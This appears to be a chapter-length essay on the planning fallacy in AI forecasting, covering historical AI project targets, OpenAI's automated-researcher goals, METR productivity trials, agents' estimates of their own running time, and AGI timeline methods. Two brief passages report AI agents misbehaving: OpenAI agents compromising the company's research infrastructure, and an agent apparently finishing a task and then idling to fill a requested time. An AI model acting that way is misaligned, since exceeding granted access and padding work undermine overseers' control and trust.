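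The Dartmouth project gave artificial intelligence its name. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues proposed that ten men study the subject for two months. They thought a carefully selected group could make "a significant advance" on one or more problems, such as getting machines to use language or improve themselves. In *AI prediction case study 1*, Armstrong and two co-authors call the predictions very wrong because every task proved much harder than the organizers had claimed.

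That seems too harsh. The proposal promised an advance on at least one problem if the group worked together for a summer, and the group never did. In *The Dartmouth Conference*, McCarthy (1987) recalls, without consulting documents, that he asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $15,000 and got $7,500. The money came in December, when most people already had firm plans for the summer. Some of the people he invited never came, almost everyone else stayed only briefly and at times that did not all overlap, and there was "no real joint work." The organizers underestimated how hard it would be to get ten busy people into one place, the kind of obstacle that also delayed Kahneman's textbook.

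McCarthy was optimistic partly because he had heard of a Rand Corporation summer study on a defense topic that people judged successful. Armstrong suspects that the organizers also relied on their own record of solving hard problems with simple models. They may therefore have taken a kind of outside view, but with reference classes that were of little use for predicting progress in AI. The results that McCarthy could trace to his own summer project came later. They included a program that proved geometry theorems, finished by 1959, and some of the ideas behind the programming language Lisp, which he began in 1958.

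Japan's trade ministry gave the Fifth Generation project ten years and more than ¥50 billion, and the main project ended on schedule. Its engineers built parallel computers that ran logic programs quickly, but by then ordinary machines had become cheap and fast enough that few companies wanted the new ones. When the end date is fixed, trouble reduces what a project delivers instead of delaying it, so someone who looked only at delays would count this project as a success. The project fits the 2003 definition of the planning fallacy, which includes overestimated benefits, better than it fits the older definitions.

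Tesla's forecasts for driverless cars best fit the older definitions of the planning fallacy. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, repeatedly missed the dates he had set. On a call with investors in July 2023, he admitted that his earlier predictions had been too optimistic, then said he thought the cars would drive better than humans by the end of that year. Tesla opened a small taxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car. Musk knew his record and still forecast as if it did not apply, but he also had a commercial reason to name early dates, because Tesla had been selling a self-driving package since 2016.

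OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set a four-year target for alignment, getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. It promised the project a fifth of the computing power it had already secured. Both leaders of the team left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. The deadline is still months away, but in September 2026 OpenAI wrote that it did not yet know how to use aligned systems to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors. Companies, like curriculum teams, can abandon a plan long before its deadline, and a count of finished projects leaves out those abandoned plans.

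### The research intern

OpenAI's other two targets date from October 2025. In a post reproduced in *automated research* (Kellogg, 2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set internal goals of an automated research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He added, "We may totally fail at this goal." The Information attributed the dates to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and reported them as what the company expected to happen. Altman's post presented the dates as goals and The Information presented them as predictions, but in both accounts the people naming the dates were also directing the work.

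On September 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced that the company had met the first goal "according to our measurements." If so, an eleven-month project finished on time despite a serious interruption. In July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks.

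Whether OpenAI met its goal depends on the definition of "intern." In March, Heaven (2026) described the goal in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* as an "autonomous" intern that could handle tasks that take a person a few days. In September, OpenAI defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks "under human direction," including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI's definition allows these interventions, but it would be hard to call the system autonomous.

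The definition also doesn't include a required success rate. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed unaided rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. These rates are more than enough for tasks of those lengths if "can carry out" means "sometimes succeeds", but far too low if it means succeeding four times out of five.

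Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's caveat that part of the improvement may have come from changes in which tasks researchers delegated. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. If researchers delegated equal numbers of each, the overall success rate would be 52%. If they then delegated four monitoring tasks for every coding task, the rate would rise to 68% even if the agents had not improved.

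Other assessments are more favorable. In July, Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that he would choose the company's latest model over a human intern for most tasks. Infobae describes an internal poll in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a 2024 model and a mid-career engineer. These answers suggest that the system is useful, but they all come from employees of the company that set the target.

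It is reasonable to count OpenAI's forecast of the intern as a weak success. The forecasters predicted roughly the right amount of progress over eleven months, but nobody had set the criterion for success beforehand.

### The automated researcher

The target for March 2028 is even harder to judge. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* (2025) reports that in October 2025 Altman said the goal was to have a true automated researcher by March 2028 "and define what that means." The September report describes a system that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment. Pachocki's description, reported by Heaven, is more ambitious: "a whole research lab in a data center."

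Extending the published trend does not settle the matter. The rate of unaided success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35% in seven months, which multiplied the odds of success by 3.6. If the odds kept growing at that rate for another 17 months, the success rate would be about 92% in March 2028. But this is one short trend, partly due to changes in the mix of tasks, and a system that reliably finishes a day's assignment may still be unable to choose a good research question.

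The November report gives some evidence about that harder part. OpenAI asked its researchers where the central ideas for two recent models came from. The researchers responsible for the first stage of training credited people with all of the ideas for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. They described developing ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, and one said his main idea worked well only after the agent suggested a change. Researchers on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026), agents still struggle with research judgment and planning experiments.

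A fair test of the forecast would require OpenAI to publish a list of research projects in advance. It would also need a limit on human help, a required success rate and an outside judge. Without these, people could disagree in April 2028 about whether the forecast came true even if they agreed on everything the system could do.

Vague criteria are especially useful to a developer with something to promote. Shah (2025), in *OpenAI will have 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028, Sam Altman*, reported the targets alongside a restructuring that gave OpenAI new ways to raise capital. An early date can attract investors and recruits, which is the motive behind strategic misrepresentation in public works. A railway promoter eventually has to show what the railway cost, but a developer who names an early date for a loosely defined result can announce success when the date arrives. Promotion therefore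 makes the dates too early, but vague criteria hide some of the misses, so a record of targets that developers grade themselves will look more accurate than the forecasts were.

### From famous cases to a reference class

The seven targets above are not a reference class, because the outcomes helped to determine which ones people remember. A reader of Armstrong, in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, raised this problem about one of the cases there, objecting that it had been included because the forecaster turned out to be somewhat right. For developers' targets the bias more likely favors misses, because a late product makes a better story than a punctual one. Its size is easy to calculate:

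odds of a miss on the list = odds of a miss among all targets × how many times likelier people are to remember a miss

Suppose developers miss half of their targets, and people are nine times as likely to remember a missed target as one that was met. Then 90% of the remembered targets will be misses. If developers missed 80% of their targets, the figure would be 97%. The remembered targets would therefore look much the same in both cases, although developers meet 50% of their targets in the first case and only 20% in the second.

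A sampling rule would avoid this. One version is:

1. Choose the organizations by something known beforehand, such as the 30 that spent the most on AI research in 2015.
2. Collect every statement from 2016 to 2021, in their official announcements, investor calls and funding proposals, that names a result of their own AI work and a date at most five years away.
3. Keep only the first date for each project, so that a developer who misses a new date every year does not dominate the sample.
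4. Ask someone who does not know the outcomes to write a success criterion from the original wording, and report how many statements were too vague for one.
5. Have an outsider judge the results, and count canceled projects as misses.

Suppose this produced 40 targets, of which developers met 14 on time and another 10 within twice the time allowed. These counts are invented to show what a usable reference class would provide. With them, a new target would have about a 35% chance of being met on time and a 60% chance within twice the time. OpenAI allowed 29 months for the automated researcher, and twice that would run to August 2030.

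Even a well-chosen reference class from those years could produce overly pessimistic forecasts for 2028 if AI tools now make AI research much faster. Developers may not be good at judging how large that speed-up is.

### How much time developers think AI saves

In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomized trial that compared programmers' forecasts of how much time AI would save them with its measured effect. Sixteen experienced programmers supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but using it increased their working time by 19%. Afterwards, they still believed AI had cut their working time by 20%.

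Outside experts were further off: economists predicted a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%. The observers were thus more optimistic than the actors, the opposite of what happened with the computer tutorial. The error also differs slightly from the planning fallacy, since the programmers were forecasting what a tool would save and had no record of past savings to neglect. Doing the work didn't correct the programmers' belief, which is unsurprising because nobody does the same task both with and without AI, so a programmer never sees how long it would have taken the other way.

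The first trial found the slowdown with early-2025 tools, on projects the programmers already knew well. In February 2026 METR reported on a follow-up begun in August 2025. Programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, although both confidence intervals included no effect. METR considered these estimates unreliable and thought they probably understated the time saved, because some programmers refused to take part without AI and others withheld tasks they did not want to do without it. AI very likely helps programmers more now than it did in early 2025, but the trial can no longer reliably measure how much more.

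The first trial's result about beliefs may hold true for longer than its result about speed. In September OpenAI wrote that its data fitted the impression of many of its staff that agents were meaningfully accelerating research. Similar impressions were wrong in 2025, so counts of work done are a useful supplement, although they do not measure acceleration either. By mid-August OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) points out that this ratio shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

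### AI models' estimates of their own running time

If agents do more of the work, they may also do more of the planning. In two 2026 studies, researchers asked language models how long a task would take them. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, gave four models 68 tasks, such as writing code or summarizing a text. The median ratio of estimated to actual time was 6.1 for GPT-5 and 3.6 for GPT-4o, but 0.55 and 0.78 for two small open models, which usually guessed too low. The studies' best-known result, that models overestimate by four to seven times, therefore fits only the two GPT models.

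The tasks took between 1 and 90 seconds, and Roy and Christenfeld found that people also overestimate the duration of tasks shorter than two minutes, so these results don't show that models err in the opposite direction from people. Garikaparthi argues that models overestimate because they have learned from text how long things take people but have no access to their own speed, which depends on the hardware and how busy it is.

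In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) provide better evidence. They asked three newer agents to forecast 222 tasks in programming, office work and research, then ran each task separately with no time limit.

| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Median running time | 13 minutes | 10 minutes | 6 minutes |
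| Forecasts that were too high | 63% | 66% | 83% |
| Average ratio of forecast to running time | 1.3 | 1.4 | 3 |
| Typical error in either direction | 2.6 times | 2.9 times | 3.8 times |

The forecasts were informative, since they rose roughly in proportion to the actual running times. In a pilot study, two older models forecast about an hour and a half almost regardless of the task. One of them looked well calibrated on average, but only because its runs happened to average 85 minutes.

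The newer forecasts would still be inaccurate if their average were corrected. Dividing all of Astra's forecasts by 1.4 would remove its bias but leave a typical error of at least a factor of two. Similarly, the students who linked the computer tutorial to their past experience made predictions that were about right on average but individually inaccurate.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko contrast the agents' overestimates with the planning fallacy in people. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because an agent works on one task until it stops, with no other commitments and no delay in starting. Other commitments and late starts caused most of the students' error, and the surgeons' underestimates came from the time when they were not operating. An agent running a month-long project would have to wait for computers, other agents and people's decisions, and neither study tested forecasts for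 such projects.

The agents also decided when they had finished, so some forecasts may have been too high only because the agent stopped early. In a related experiment, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told the agents how long to work. On one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour. Astra kept to a requested time much better than it forecast how long a task needed, but in 14 of 158 runs whose transcripts could be classified, it appeared to finish the task and then slept.

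Agents have one advantage over human planners because they can repeat the same task many times from a fresh start. Ten such runs would provide a small reference class for that exact task, without any need to ask the agent for a forecast. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko mostly ran each task only once under each condition, so their results do not show how much a task's running time varies between runs.

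## Forecasts of when AI will reach a given level

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing most office work as well as people. Most published timelines do not rest on a plan, and past forecasts about AI have been wrong in both directions, some too early and others too late. These facts weaken the argument, based on the planning fallacy, that advanced AI will come later than forecasters expect because plans run late, as they do for theses, railways and power stations.

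### Who is forecasting, and from what

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people at most mental work, though definitions vary. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of Google DeepMind's founders, revised their AGI forecasts in late 2026, as Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) and Inc. Russia reported. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast a related milestone from trends and a computer model. The other forecasts in the table are survey answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a panel of experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an online poll of 103 AI researchers.

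| Forecaster | Position | Basis | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, October 2026 | Actor | Judgment | AGI in two to three years |
| Legg, November 2026 | Actor | Judgment | 65% chance of AGI by 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Observers | Trends and a model | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers, probably in 2027 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | Mostly observers | Survey | AGI in 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
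| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | Observers | Survey | AGI in 2047, if it comes before 2100 |
| 103 AI researchers, October 2026 | Some of both | Survey | 22% think AGI exists, and another 44% expect it within five years |

Unlike OpenAI's target of an automated researcher by March 2028, these forecasts are not project schedules. Hassabis and Legg know their company's plans and may share a planner's optimism, but the other forecasters have no plans of their own to be optimistic about.

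The argument still partly applies to forecasts based on trends. A trend in AI continues only if companies build enough data centers, and these construction projects can run late. Delays would slow progress to the extent that it depends on more computing power.

Planners' dates usually slip, but Hassabis's have moved earlier. In December 2025 he said AGI was five to ten years away, and by October 2026 he said it was two to three. He had learned more about AI agents by then, but he also acknowledged that he used some urgent language to make governments and the public take the technology seriously. His dates may be partly strategic.

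Much of the gap between 2028 and 2050 comes from definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had to imagine a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. Its median expert also gave only an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the 2050 date is conditional on that agreement. If we treat the group's medians as one person's beliefs, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The conditional forecast reaches 75% in 2065, so the unconditional chance reaches 50% in about 2057.

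Even the same forecasters give very different dates when the question changes. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports on a tournament the institute ran in 2022. Superforecasters predicted that "advanced AI", which had to pass a two-hour Turing test and three other tests, would arrive in 2060. In a survey just after the tournament, they gave only a 13% chance that cheap AI could fully replace human labor by 2070. Anyone correcting a timeline therefore first needs to know which event it refers to.

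### Forecasts that were too late and forecasts that were too early

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities forecasters had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
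| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters were further off. But these errors are weaker evidence than four independent errors would be, because a single mistake about how fast language models would improve could have caused all of them.

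The same people, however, overestimated progress in climate technology. The two groups' median forecasts for carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024 were 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes, but plants captured only 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, against forecasts of $4.50 and $3.50. Capture plants are physical projects with announced plans, so the planners may have committed the planning fallacy and the forecasters may have believed them.

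More recent forecasts of AI benchmarks have also tended to be too low. METR's time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In spring 2026 the institute's panel forecast the horizon at 80% success for the end of the year. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

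The median expert in a survey expected the best AI score in 2026 on a set of hard programming problems to be 14%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that a model scored 33% soon after the survey ended. However, a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five when the median expert expected about two.

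Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd estimates that what the leaders expected in six months took between six and 18 months. The computer tutorial study showed the same pattern, with actors predicting dates that were too early and observers predicting dates that were too late. Todd's comparison is informal, and he was one of the forecasters he scored, but laboratory leaders do expect faster progress than survey respondents, as his comparison implies. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of laboratory leaders' warnings.

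Forecasts of AI's progress in mathematics have been both too late and too early. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. *2025 in AI predictions* records that another forecaster gave a 60% chance that one series of OpenAI models would solve such a problem during 2025, but none did. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026, though Todd notes that formal validation could take years. If the solution holds up, the survey's median was about 28 years too late and the other forecaster was about one year too early.

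Outsiders have sometimes been too optimistic as well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred, though it argues that as a group they should not change their views much as a result. In one survey, respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, to reach 88% by the end of 2025, but it reached 81%. However, they expected only about half the revenue that the leading AI companies went on to earn.

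Forecasters have also revised their dates in both directions. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026), which follows a set of individual forecasters, in 2025 only one of them moved his date for AGI earlier, while everyone who revised between January and April 2026 did so. If forecasters' dates were reliably too early, most revisions would make them later.

### Turning pace into dates

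*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, describes AI taking over programming and then AI research, and becoming far more capable than people, all during 2027. The scenario made enough dated predictions for its authors to score it. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that the quantities it tracked had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace.

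A pace ratio is a version of Kahneman and Tversky's change of units. Instead of asking for a date, it asks how long things are taking compared with the forecast, which one can measure long before the final event. It converts into a percentage overrun in time:

overrun = (1 ÷ pace) − 1

In the scenario, the year of transformation runs from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029, as the authors say. The table repeats the calculation for other estimates of the pace.

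| Pace | Overrun | Transformation begins | Transformation ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 72% | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 65% | 54% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | 33% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | 19% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

All four figures come from the authors' own grading. Averages over categories of prediction ranged from 58% to 66%. Across the 15 individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%. The authors preferred the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which they thought deserved less weight. This is sensible, but the choice of average moves the start by almost a year.

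The ratio also depends on which prediction progress is compared with. METR's time horizon at 80% success was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the forecasters' model that matched the scenario's speed, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had originally published, which contained an error. Progress also scored low on their estimate of how much AI speeds up research. In a reply quoted by Second Thoughts, one of the forecasters said this was mostly because they had revised their view of the starting level, rather than because the speed-up had grown slowly.

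Besides lengthening the timeline, the authors allowed for an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and research staff. Their model then put the transformation between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the estimated pace to between 70% and 90%. At a pace of 75%, AI that companies would rather keep than their human programmers would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028.

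Kahneman and Tversky's 1977 method uses the percentage overruns of other, finished projects, whereas this ratio comes from the first months of the same forecast. The method here is closer to earned value management, since it assumes that the pace so far will continue, even though *AI 2027* describes accelerating progress.

### Reference classes for an event that has never happened

The first two of Kahneman and Tversky's five steps require a reference class and its distribution of outcomes. AGI has no completed outcomes to average, at least by the stricter definitions. If somebody predicted in 1966 that AGI would take 20 years, we know that it has taken at least 60, but not how long it will take in total. Statisticians call such observations censored. Averaging them gives only a lower bound, however many there are.

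Past predictions of human-level AI are a misleading reference class. Until such AI arrives, every prediction whose date has passed was too early. Predictions that will turn out to be too late cannot yet be counted as errors, so the record would show only optimism even if forecasters as a whole were too pessimistic.

Some forecasters in the 2022 tournament cited the poor record of earlier AI predictions as a reason for choosing later dates. Anyone who moves those forecasters' dates later for the same reason will be correcting for that record twice.

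Ambitious technologies in general make a better reference class, because some of them have succeeded. Tom Davidson took this approach in a 2021 report on "semi-informative priors" for the funder Open Philanthropy. According to Issawiki's *Reference class forecasting on human achievements argument for AI timelines*, work of this kind uses classes such as ambitious technologies and notable mathematical conjectures. Davidson's report then adjusts for inputs such as the number of researchers and spending on computation.

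A simple version shows how such a prior behaves. One picks a chance of success for the first year of trying, 1/k, and lowers it as years pass without success. By a generalization of Laplace's rule of succession, after n failed years the chance of success within the next m years is

m ÷ (k + n + m − 1)

The first-year chance of success comes from the reference class. Suppose ambitious technologies suggest a first-year chance of one in 300. After 70 years of failure since the Dartmouth project of 1956, the chance of success in the next ten years is 10 ÷ 379, or 2.6%. If the first-year chance is one in 100, the ten-year chance is 5.6%.

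Counting effort instead of years changes the result more. Suppose AI research grows so fast that the next decade will contain as much of it as the past 70 years did. If the past effort counts as 70 trials, the next decade adds another 70, and the chance becomes 70 ÷ 439, or 16%. These numbers are illustrative, but a forecaster who accepts the same reference class can still get a figure six times as high by changing the unit. The calculation also ignores what present systems can do, so it suits someone who knows little beyond how long people have been trying.

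Earlier benchmark forecasts are the reference class with the most completed outcomes, and they suggest moving the survey forecasts earlier. But benchmark scores are not the event in question. Epoch AI observes that two people can expect the same scores and still disagree about AGI because one of them thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to it. We can learn from the record that both underestimated the scores, but not which of them is right about AGI.

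Another possible reference class is past forecasts of the inputs to AI progress. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective on earlier models of AI timelines by Davidson and Ajeya Cotra. The models were close on spending and the price of computing power, but they used a figure of 30% a year for gains from better algorithms when the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, 30% growth multiplies efficiency by 3.7 and 200% growth multiplies it by 243, so one wrong input can make a model's forecast far too slow even when most of its inputs are right.

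### The five steps without a measured ρ

Suppose a forecaster's intuitive estimate is five years, and she takes 25 years as the average for her reference class (both numbers are invented). Kahneman and Tversky's 1977 formula gives a corrected estimate of 25 + ρ × (5 − 25) years, where ρ is predictability.

Waiting times are skewed, so the table also gives the calculation on a logarithmic scale. This version assumes that the class has a median of 25 years and that 90% of it falls between 5 and 125 years.

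| ρ | Corrected estimate | Median, logarithmic scale | 90% interval, logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 21 years | 18 years | 4 to 88 years |
| 0.5 | 15 years | 11 years | 3 to 45 years |
| 0.8 | 9 years | 7 years | 3 to 18 years |

Counting from 2026, the corrected estimate is 2047, 2041 or 2035, depending only on ρ. Nobody has measured ρ for forecasts of AGI, because measuring it takes many forecasts with known outcomes. The method of comparing pairs offers a partial substitute, which is to count how often forecasters correctly said which of two past AI milestones would come first. But ordering milestones such as an olympiad gold medal and a benchmark score may be easier than ordering events decades apart.

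The class average is no more certain. If it were 15 years instead of 25, the three corrected estimates would be 13, 10 and 7 years. The formula also doesn't account for a bias that forecasters share. If they tend to give dates that are too late, as the benchmark record suggests, correcting toward an even later average makes their forecasts worse.

Todd describes something similar in his own forecasts. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or return to the older trend, and he often forecast a point halfway between the two. This was in effect a regressive prediction with a multiplier of 0.5. Progress turned out to be faster than he forecast. This one trend doesn't show that his method was wrong, because regressive predictions are meant to be right on average over many trends, some of which would have slowed down.

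The interval is more useful here than the best guess. In the table, the late end falls from 88 years to 18 as ρ rises, but the early end stays at three or four years. The early end is this stable partly because of the numbers chosen, particularly the forecaster's guess of five years. With these numbers, the value of ρ matters to someone planning pensions for 2070 but may not matter to someone deciding what to prepare for by 2030.

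An individual expert's interval is probably too narrow for forecasting when AI will reach a given level. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the total variation came from disagreement between experts and about half from uncertainty within each expert's own forecast. The standard deviation of the pooled forecast is therefore about 1.4 (√2) times that of a typical expert's forecast. A forecaster who has no reason to trust one expert over another should use the pooled forecast.

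A forecaster who widens an interval should extend both ends. In 2022, the superforecasters' 90% interval for the arrival of advanced AI ran from 2035 to 2120, and the experts' ran from 2029 to 2097. The planning fallacy is a reason to make the late end later, and the olympiad result, to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, is a reason to make the early end earlier.

### Extending the trend

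The argument for extrapolating from trends is that forecasters have struggled to do better. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend, and the median of their forecasts did not clearly beat it either. The individual forecasters also failed to beat a rule that predicted no change, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities.

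METR's time horizon is the trend forecasters most often extend. Suppose the horizon at 80% success is 3.1 hours in May 2026 and doubles either every four months or every seven, two rates forecasters have debated.

| Length of task | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Working day (8 hours) | October 2026 | February 2027 |
| Working month (167 hours) | April 2028 | September 2029 |
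| Working year (2,000 hours) | June 2029 | October 2031 |

The panel's median expert expected AI to reach the eight-hour mark in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2028, so both assumed a sharp slowdown. Extending the trend avoids the planning fallacy because the calculation doesn't use anyone's schedule. Its main weakness is that the horizon depends on which tasks one measures.

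Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, horizons at 50% success are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and two or three times shorter on randomly chosen work inside AI companies. If horizons double every four months, a constant factor of two or three delays the date when AI reaches a given horizon by only four to six months.

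Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the factor is not constant. He finds that the horizon at 80% success for real work inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He attributes this to a selection effect, because benchmark tasks must be gradable by machine and such tasks tend to be tidier than ordinary work. Redwood Research does not think the gap is growing rapidly. How fast the gap grows matters more than its size. If the horizon for real work doubles every eight months instead of every four, it reaches a working month in March 2030 instead of April 2028, even with no gap at the start.

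Naam's evidence on the growth rate covers only a few months at one company, and researchers there choose which tasks to give their agents. But it concerns the work that AI would have to automate. In October, OpenAI's agents still completed fewer than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks without help, although METR's tests had put an earlier Anthropic model's success rate at 80% for tasks of about three hours.

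Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead now prefer to forecast by extrapolating how much AI speeds up programmers. Their simple model assumes that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median guesses in August 2026 were a current speed-up of two times, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 times when AI can replace human programmers. The speed-up minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. But if the current speed-up is only 1.04 times, which he treats as roughly a lower bound, it takes almost nine doublings and the date becomes spring 2030.

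Kokotajlo was struck that he got nearly the same date by extrapolating time horizons, programmers' speed-ups and company revenue. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the parameters for all three extrapolations. The three forecasters admit that they may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results first.

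### The forecasts of November 2026

On November 5, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave forecasters unusually direct evidence. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and estimated that the company's Claude models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) puts the figure at 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI's contribution to research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

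The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone was now speeding up progress by 1.7 times. Three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of this had been less than 4%. They calculate that this is five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*, which progress had seemed to be trailing. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

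Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's warning that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. If so, some of the apparent acceleration is regression toward the mean.

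Lifland and colleagues nonetheless moved their forecasts considerably earlier. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best human researchers would arrive before 2029. In November, all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their simpler extrapolations put the arrival of AI able to replace the best researchers between July 2027 and mid-2028, while their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, put it in February 2027. They published quickly and acknowledge that their modeling may contain errors.

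Most of these methods rely on the same evidence, METR's estimate, so their agreement adds little support. If that estimate is too high, nearly all of them will give dates that are too early. If a forecast moves by more than a year after one report, either its interval was too narrow before the report or the forecast moved too far afterward.

Some of the same forecasters have made adjustments of the kind Kahneman and Tversky recommend. When the model at the time gave December 2028 for an earlier milestone, Lifland set his own median at 2030 because he expected the model to contain unknown mistakes. By August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate, and he again added time, though less. Halstead thought his model was too confident and cut its chance of automated programming by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. He had no reference class of past models to help him calculate the size of the cut.

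All these forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, just as an expert forecasting revenue may leave out war. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of some milestone by 2030 without a slowdown. If there is a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it, the overall chance is 0.7 × 60%, or 42%. A forecast that leaves out a slowdown can therefore be too early even if every trend in it continues. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for a deliberate slowdown before METR's report came out.

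## Estimates of the risk from advanced AI

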